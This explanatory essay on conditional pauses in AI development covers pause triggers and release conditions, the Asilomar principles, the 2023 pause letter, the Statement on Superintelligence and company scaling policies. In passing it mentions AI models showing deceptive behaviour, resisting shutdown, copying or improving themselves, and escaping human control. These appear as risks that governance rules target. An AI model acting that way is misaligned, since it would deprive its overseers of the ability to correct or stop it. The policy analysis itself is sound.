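# Conditional pauses in AI development: triggers, enforcement and the question of shared values

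## What a conditional pause is and where the idea began

A conditional pause is a rule that stops AI development, or prevents it from starting, unless stated conditions hold. The rule may be a company's promise to stop training a model that shows a dangerous ability, or a treaty in which states ban the most advanced AI until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Between 2014 and 2017, philosophers and AI researchers wrote down the moral condition that many of these proposals still echo. In 2023, an open letter demanded a pause from companies and governments. By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company was calling for slower progress, though not a halt.

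Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), companies and regulators use the phrase to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text and other data. The total, called training compute, is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is a popular target for limits because a regulator can estimate it before a training run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that progress would continue under a fixed cap, because better data and algorithms would still improve models.

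Superintelligence means AI that exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagined cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and thought that early versions might quickly build more advanced ones. This process, in which AI models build better models that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. If it happened fast, people would have little time between the first warning and a system they could no longer restrain, which is one reason to settle the rules of a pause in advance. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend for it.

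### The five parts of a rule

A conditional pause could, for example, be written into a law covering AI models whose training uses more than 10^26 operations. A national safety institute would test each model every month during training. If the model broke into a mock bank network without human help in at least five of ten attempts, the developer would have to stop training it, and data centre operators would have to cut off the computing power for that run or pay a heavy fine. Training could resume once the institute's testers had tried and failed for thirty days to make the model attack a network.

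The law has five parts, and so does any complete conditional pause:

1. A restriction. Here it is further training of one model. The developer may still sell its older models, and anyone may train small ones.
2. A trigger, the observation or decision that starts the pause: five break-ins out of ten.
3. Someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the pause may end: the institute.
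4. A means of enforcement: the data centre operators, and the fine that keeps them honest.
5. A release condition, which must be true before anyone relaxes or lifts the pause: thirty days of failed attempts.

Without a release condition, the law would permanently ban finishing that model. If the developer ran the test itself, a company that had spent heavily on the training run would decide whether its own model passed. A release condition can also loosen a restriction without ending it. Finke, writing about treaties that cap training compute, uses "relaxation condition" for whatever allows the signatories to raise the cap, and "termination condition" for the special case that ends the agreement for good.

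Real proposals tend to define some parts precisely and leave others vague. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it summarises in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. States would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, determine that risks such as loss of control have become unacceptable. This specifies who decides, but the trigger is a judgement about acceptability rather than a count of break-ins like the one in the invented law. Two competent institutes could therefore disagree about the same model.

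### Stopping when, and not starting until

A conditional pause either stops AI development when a stated event happens or keeps it from starting until a stated condition is met. The best-known version of the first form is the if-then commitment, a promise to stop work if a model shows a stated dangerous ability and stated safeguards are not in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such promises as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes an example of the second form, a worldwide halt that could end once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. Work on narrow AI systems for problems in biology and medicine could continue during the halt.

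The difference matters when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Suppose the institute's test in the invented law yields no usable result for three months. Under the law as written, training continues because no trigger has occurred. If the law instead banned training above 10^26 operations until the institute had certified the model as harmless, the developer would have to wait. While the tests are immature, this choice of default may matter more than the level of the threshold.

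A "stop when X" rule also depends on people writing down X before it happens. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines what a cautious person would have written in 2020: pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The essay argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now, as though they had made that promise in 2020. A company can fairly answer that it made no such promise. Still, the thought experiment exposes a weakness in these rules, which is that people get used to warning signs over time.

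Once a pause has begun, the two forms converge, since a developer that stopped because of X needs to know what Y would let it restart. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in the paper for himself, separates both from "building the brakes", which means giving a society the option to stop in case stronger evidence of danger arrives. Someone can favour building the brakes without favouring a halt today.

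In the debates of 2023, some writers used "conditional pause" only for rules that would take effect if a model showed certain abilities in a test, and they called a ban on all models more advanced than those of the day unconditional. A wider sense of the term is more useful, because a ban that ends when a stated condition is met is also conditional.

### Safety conditions and values conditions

X and Y can be about quite different things. A safety condition, such as the break-in test, concerns whether a developer can build and run a system without unacceptable harm. A values condition concerns whether AI serves values that people share, or whether people have agreed to have it built at all.

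A safety condition and a values condition can each be met without the other. A superintelligence might never malfunction and always obey its owner, who might use it to rule everyone else. That system would meet a safety condition that covers only accidents and loss of control, but fail almost any values condition. Conversely, a large majority might vote for a system whose makers do not know how to control it.

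The phrase "shaped by shared values" is ambiguous in another way. It can refer to the values built into an AI, which determine what the system will refuse to do, whose interests it weighs and how it treats people of different faiths, or to the values by which a society decides whether to build the system at all. Suppose a company successfully trains a model to respect human dignity and cultural diversity, in a country where most citizens never wanted it built. The company has done well in the first sense, but in the second it has overridden the people whose values it claims to respect.

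The evidence also differs. Researchers test a model's behaviour to check its values, but those tests can't show whether a society consents. That requires asking people, through elections, polls or assemblies.

### Widely shared ideals: Bostrom and Asilomar

The wording about shared values goes back to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the common good principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that people should build superintelligence only if it benefits the whole of humanity and serves "widely shared ethical ideals". *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, places the principle on page 254, in a section on collaboration.

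In that section, Bostrom worried about racing. If several projects are close to building powerful AI and the winner takes most of the gains, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Cooperation would help, and it is easiest to agree on early, while nobody knows who will win. But at that stage, few people take the matter seriously enough to negotiate a treaty. People could adopt a moral norm in the meantime. One participant in the reading group doubted that the norm would last, because everyone would favour it beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share.

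Bostrom granted that the formulation was vague. He suggested that firms and individuals adopt it voluntarily at first, that states might later write it into law and treaty, and that someone would eventually have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements. He gave one example, a "windfall clause" by which a firm pledges to distribute any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. The clause makes the half of the principle about benefit more specific, but he proposed nothing comparable for the half about ethical ideals.

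The phrase reached a much larger audience three years later. In early January 2017, AI researchers and scholars met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2017). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the conference. The last of its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Common Good", is that superintelligence "should only be developed" to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit humanity as a whole. The wording clearly draws on Bostrom, but the principle adds that the benefit should not go to just "one state or organization". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and more than 2,300 others signed the principles, and a California legislative resolution recites them (LegiScan).

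Other principles on the list show that the drafters had both meanings of shared values in mind but did not distinguish them. Under principle 10, there should be assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems will "align with human values", and under principle 11, systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Both concern the values built into AI systems, whereas principle 23 concerns the purpose for which people build superintelligence. Principle 22 is a safety condition requiring strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively.

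Neither Bostrom nor the Asilomar principles specify what happens if the condition is not met. Of the five parts, each text includes a restriction (on developing superintelligence) and something like a release condition (service to shared ideals), but neither names anyone to decide whether a project meets the condition or provides a way to stop one that does not. Later campaigners changed "should only" to "must not until", which is the change needed to turn either sentence into a conditional pause.

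The condition was also poorly defined. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018), a scholarly critique of such declarations, lists "widely shared ethical ideals" among their underspecified terms and notes that the declarations don't explain how to negotiate between conflicting ideals. In their paper on public policy, Bostrom and colleagues looked for policy changes, such as more effort on safety, that people with many different values would each have reason to want if superintelligence were coming, rather than trying to list the shared ideals.

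### The open letter of March 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

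The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter said other AI research should continue, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there. As precedents, the signatories cited other technologies that society had held back, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

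The text contains both kinds of condition. The signatories wrote that laboratories should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, which is mainly a condition about safety. They also asked whether people should automate away all jobs, or develop minds that might replace humanity, and insisted that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This second condition is about consent, and making a system perfectly safe would not satisfy it.

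The letter was incomplete as a rule for when to pause and when to resume. It did not define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's own FAQ referred to "larger" models, which is a different test because a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. The weakest part was the condition for ending the pause. The letter set a minimum of six months and called for protocols to be developed in that time, but it did not require them to be finished before the pause ended, so a laboratory could have resumed after six months without any.

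No laboratory signed up to the pause. Within days, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4. The company that most concerned the signatories was therefore doing roughly what they asked for the moment, but it had accepted no condition and could start again whenever it liked.

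No government tried to impose a moratorium, the letter's fallback. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that an American moratorium would be challenged in court immediately, because there is a good though untested case that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers using lawfully gathered data to train a model. It also doubted that the government could enforce one. In May many industry leaders who had not signed the letter, Altman among them, signed a different statement from the Center for AI Safety. As Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out, it was a single 22-word sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no request for a pause.

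When the six months ended in September, Axios reported that AI development was "still charging ahead", but credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because GPT-4 and the chatbots around it were alarming people anyway, and the institute had reason to judge its own campaign favourably. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, said in the same document, "No new laws have passed." Outside the campaign, the technology investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.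 Other critics complained that the signatories were exaggerating what current models could do.

The campaigners themselves moved away from the fixed term. By September, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was talking to Axios about "slowing down" AI. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, replaced the time limit with a condition. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* quotes him as wanting more powerful models on hold until they meet agreed safety standards, and as predicting that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was also open-ended, and it added public consent to the conditions for lifting the restriction. By September 2026 a laboratory head was asking for restraint too. Without calling for a halt, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,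 asked for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

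## The case for prohibition until scientists agree and the public consents

Some people want governments to prohibit superintelligence now and permit it only once stated conditions are met. The ban would not need an alarming test result to trigger it, and the debate would be about whether to lift it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, launched the best-known text of this kind, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025.

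### What the signatories ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns safety, and the second concerns values.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no fixed term and does not restrict ordinary AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and signed the statement, stressed this difference in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He reads the rule as applying only to work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Critics who thought superintelligence was many years away therefore had no reason to expect any effect on current projects, though this becomes less reassuring as models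 improve.

The signatories have little else in common. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland, evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and Prince Harry. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi said that he and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan had joined the statement, according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology.

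The number of signatures is less certain. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 at the launch. By July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 in both February and June. The institute's figure is probably not a live count, since it didn't change in four months, so the website's lower figure is safer to cite.

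The institute followed the statement with a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles under five headings. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March, in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. By 5 December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it, among them Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft.

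One principle repeats the prohibition but requires scientists to agree that development "can be done" safely, where the earlier version said "will be done". Proof that a safe method exists would satisfy the newer version. The earlier version also requires confidence that the people building superintelligence will use that method, which is harder to show when several companies are racing.

Most of the rules the declaration adds on human control would still apply after scientists and the public had approved superintelligence. It requires powerful systems to have an off-switch and bars developers from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Independent overseers must review a highly autonomous system before development starts if nobody can be sure of controlling it. It is hard to see how anyone could build superintelligence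 by recursive self-improvement without breaking one of these rules.

The declaration also covers values in much more detail. Its signatories want AI to strengthen families and faith communities, protect individual liberty and share its benefits widely. They oppose legal personhood for AI and want democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and society. They also reject development that would irreversibly limit people's power over their own future. This is a fuller account of shared ideals than Bostrom or the Asilomar drafters gave, though a longer list gives people more to disagree with. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the American trade union federation, endorsed the five headings and "the spirit" of the principles in its own supplement, which puts work at the centre of human dignity.

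PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, wants to restrict more than either text does. It demands a worldwide halt to work on frontier models until people can build them safely "and under democratic control". Requiring democratic control rules out a superintelligence that perfectly obeys one company's chief executive, which a demand for safety alone could allow. Lasting control is also a stronger condition than initial public buy-in, because voters might approve such a system and then have no way to reverse their decision.

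Requiring both scientific agreement and public consent also helps to hold the movement together. PauseAI accepts members who worry about extinction, cyberattacks or damage to democracy, as long as they want a pause. A condition for lifting the pause that covered safety alone might satisfy only some of them. The combined demand has spread to street protests. A photograph in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) shows marchers in London who wanted development to stop until legislation provided both safety measures and democratic controls.

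### Why the builder would carry the burden of proof

The reasoning behind a default prohibition goes roughly like this:

1. If superintelligence goes wrong, the harm could be irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goals they choose.
3. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
4. So whoever wants to build superintelligence must first show that it is safe. Nobody else should have to show that it is dangerous.

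The case for prohibition rests mainly on irreversibility. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Hinton's figure is 10 to 20%. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little anyone can measure the risk. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise number, because regulators could not learn from a disaster that left no survivors, as they do from disasters involving aircraft and medicines. For the same reason, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

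The premise is weaker if AI improves gradually. Developers would then see smaller failures first and could correct them, as engineers do in other fields. Someone who expects gradual improvement can accept that extinction is irreversible and still think there will be time to stop.

Developers already train models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and the training often works. The concern is that the goals developers choose might not hold in a system far more capable than the people testing it. No one has tested this, and no one could test it fully without building such a system. This supports caution, but it also makes the required scientific consensus hard to reach, because scientists would have to agree about a system that does not exist.

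Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said in the press release for the statement, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The institute had polled Americans, and most wanted to wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. If he remembers correctly, some people at the company saw public consent as an obstacle.

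A sceptic can reply that nobody has consented to going without the cures superintelligence might bring, either. In ordinary morality, exposing strangers to a risk of death needs more justification than declining to give them a new benefit. The consent argument depends on that difference, and it is somewhat weaker for people who are already dying of something AI might cure.

If the premises hold, shifting the burden of proof to developers would follow familiar practice. A drug company must run trials before it sells a medicine, and the regulator does not have to prove the medicine harmful. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made this comparison when he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of their exchange, Tegmark's standards would require a company to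 demonstrate that its system could not overthrow the government, would not teach terrorists to make bioweapons and would not escape human control. The standards would not need to define superintelligence. Stuart Russell, another signatory, says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The signatories disagree on how heavy the burden of proof should be. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept a very low risk, because never building it also has serious downsides. No general-purpose technology has met Bengio's standard, and a society that insisted on it might wait forever. Mowshowitz's standard is more usable, but someone would have to decide how much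 risk is acceptable.

Ball rejects the shift. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to problems that people feel. An engineer writing as prof serious (2026) adds in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that rules against speculative harms protect established firms and block the experiments that would reveal the real risks. He would rather invest in detecting harm early and intervening fast. This is good advice for most AI products, but for superintelligence it assumes that people can survive and reverse the first serious harm, which the signatories doubt.

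### Can the question of whose values wait?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international ban but think talk of shared values hinders it. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online companion to the book, they call the question of whose values to give a superintelligence "moot", arguing that nobody can put any particular goals into an AI. They say they would love to have the problem of choosing.

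Yudkowsky and Soares also think that asking too early what to do with superintelligence is dangerous. Leaders who argue about this start to see superintelligence as a prize, and each wants to win it. In their view nobody would win, because the builder would not control the result. They therefore want governments to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave the use of a safe superintelligence for later. Their rule for negotiators is that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity," which the declaration breaks more than thirty times.

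For later, Yudkowsky and Soares propose what they call coherent extrapolated volition. Developers would instruct the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and to act where those wishes converge. Where people still disagreed deeply about morality, the AI would look for higher-level principles they share. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, mainly because that is the easiest group for rival parties to agree on.

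Their argument holds for the values inside a machine, provided that nobody can instil any. But "shared values" can also refer to whether people want the machine built, and the argument does not apply to that meaning. The condition of public buy-in concerns this second meaning, and a society can vote on whether to build the machine while alignment remains unsolved.

Waiting is risky even for the question of what values a machine should have. Developers may gain control of AI in stages, and once one of them can make a very powerful system mostly obedient, it will matter a great deal whom the system obeys. Bostrom's point about timing also counts against delay, because the leader will have much less reason to share once someone can aim a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a treaty to stop AI development should not depend on first settling moral philosophy, but that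 doesn't mean nobody should work on the question during the halt.

### Stopping too little and stopping too much

A default prohibition could easily forbid more than it needs to. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of overregulation are "minuscule" beside those of underregulation. She expects that badly designed rules would mostly just slow AI down by accident. She also thinks there is little risk that a society that stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, and she compares people who fear this to a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again.

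*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), written under the name wolajacy, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI progress depends in the short run on enormous investment, and that investors frighten easily. A pause would probably break the momentum and bring on an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. In this view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

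Invented numbers can illustrate where the two disagree. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of losing everything, and waiting until the conditions are met would cut that to 5%. Suppose also that wolajacy is right that never building it would be as bad as extinction, and ignore any harm from delay itself. Building now then succeeds with probability 0.80. Pausing succeeds with probability 0.95 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that development never restarts. Pausing is the better choice as long as *q* is below about 16%. If the risk of building now is instead 50%, Irving's figure, pausing is better as long as *q* is below about 47%.

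That favours Grace, even though the assumption about never building was generous to her opponent. Wolajacy's mechanism also supports a long delay better than a permanent one, since cheaper chips would keep making a restart easier, and AI research has recovered from winters before. But Grace's conclusion depends on the pause reducing the risk. If researchers learned nothing and the risk stayed at 20%, the pause would bring only delay and some chance of never restarting.

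Grace's account of the downsides of prohibition is also too narrow. A prohibition might do worse than slow things down if enforcing it required an authority powerful enough to threaten freedom. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds any national or global regime for regulating intelligence so repellent that he would rather take his chances with AI. "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well," he wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). Few people would accept extinction to preserve liberty, but many might accept a small risk of it to avoid a permanent surveillance state. If so, the size of each risk matters more than Grace allows.

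### Are the two conditions too vague to meet?

Ball raised a different complaint when the statement appeared. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the world coordinated to prevent it, and that coordination would give a global body nearly unchecked power. He particularly objected to waiting for proof of safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain demand never to build superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the release conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

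The signatories mostly answer that they were not drafting a law. In the preamble, they say they want to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each opponent knows about the others. The writer Scott Alexander defended agreeing on an aim first and then designing policies to meet it. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz agreed but thought this irrelevant, and denied that the only options were a global tyranny and building superintelligence at the first opportunity.

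This defence works for a petition. Being vague about what would satisfy the conditions even helped to bring so many people together, because they disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end. Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly certify it.

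A law could not leave that open. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. The comparison is a little unfair, since early cars could not have killed everyone, but the conditions are still stricter than the drug rules that Tegmark cites. A medicine needs an agency's approval, but not broad scientific consensus or public enthusiasm. The statement names no such agency. Because the rule forbids by default, the prohibition stays in place as long as there is any doubt about whether the conditions are met. Ball therefore has reason to fear that the prohibition would in practice be permanent.

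## The case for building on and stopping at warning signs

A rule that allows development by default avoids the risk of an accidental permanent ban. Companies keep building and stop only if a model shows a danger described in advance. People who favour this approach expect large benefits from AI and do not want to give them up for a catastrophe that may be years away or may never come. They are relying on tests to reveal dangerous abilities before anyone does great harm with them, and on developers to then keep their promises to stop.

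### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A year later, he wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on them. These commitments can cover a model's release as well as its development.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that advised anyone who asked would remove that protection. He therefore put the tripwire at the point where a model's advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice he had in mind has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

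A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get the advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can remove its refusals. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once tests showed a model nearing the tripwire.

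Under this rule, a company has to pause only if its safeguards aren't ready in time. A company that expects its models to gain a dangerous ability in two years and finishes its safeguards in eighteen months never has to stop. That gives companies a reason to prepare early, but it also makes the rule far more permissive than a limit on capability, because a company may build a model of any power if its safeguards are good enough.

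Karnofsky hoped that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on such a rule. Those who expect dangerous models next year would expect it to bring safeguards next year, and those who think such models will never arrive would expect it to require little more than testing. Meanwhile, companies would learn which tests and safeguards work, and governments could turn the successful ones into law, perhaps within about two years. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but this falls well short of setting the tripwires by law and making companies stop at them.

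He acknowledged that the idea had limits. He warned that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so people who think catastrophe is close may find any such framework too lax. If-then commitments also suit sudden disasters better than damage that builds up through many small incidents. And he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

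Careful companies might also stop while careless ones go ahead. To address this, Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" that lets a company abandon its commitments if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes sense for each company but weakens the overall arrangement. Suppose three companies have adopted it and a fourth has promised nothing. If the fourth is about to overtake them, all three may drop their commitments at once, just when the race is most dangerous. Without the clause, they might stop and leave the lead to the least careful company. Karnofsky's long-term answer was regulation and probably international coordination.

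### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind.

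Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored its models from low to critical in four categories of risk. It could keep developing a model only if the model scored "high" or lower with safeguards in place. If a model still scored critical, OpenAI had to stop developing it until better safeguards lowered the score.

Google DeepMind left itself more discretion in its first framework, from 2024. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could respond to a warning without stopping. It also decided case by case which safeguards each danger required.

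In the same year, sixteen companies jointly made a stronger promise that, as a last resort, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies would define those thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others, so a company could keep its promise and still accept a lot of risk.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

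Anthropic loosened its policy several times before it gave up the promise to pause, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help, and required only more evaluation and faster preparation instead. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

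Each change had a plausible reason, and none removed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by referring to "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now publishes its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to follow the recommendations only in certain circumstances. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review some of these reports.

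Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. It added that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

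The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed a similar concern about slowing down alone.

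The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker than it looks. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, so the old rule was still workable under uncertainty. Ambiguous results did make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The argument about competition is stronger, but Anthropic granted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance, even though an escape clause like Karnofsky's would have let it keep the promise until a reckless rival came close.

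Two promises to delay remain in Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most advanced model, it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

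Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. A model that gave novices expert help with weapons, as in Karnofsky's example, would not qualify on that ground alone, though Anthropic plans to keep its existing safeguards against that danger. The promise for when Anthropic leads also lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could then end the pause by catching up, even if no one had made the model safer.

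The default has also changed from stopping to continuing. With an escape clause, Anthropic would have to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival. Under the current rule, it has to stop only if it is confident about what its rivals are doing, and they have little reason to provide the evidence it would need. In a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it would "strongly consider" doing so.

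Critics disagreed about how bad this was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently break them later. Others felt misled. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. When the critic asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, the employees had pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

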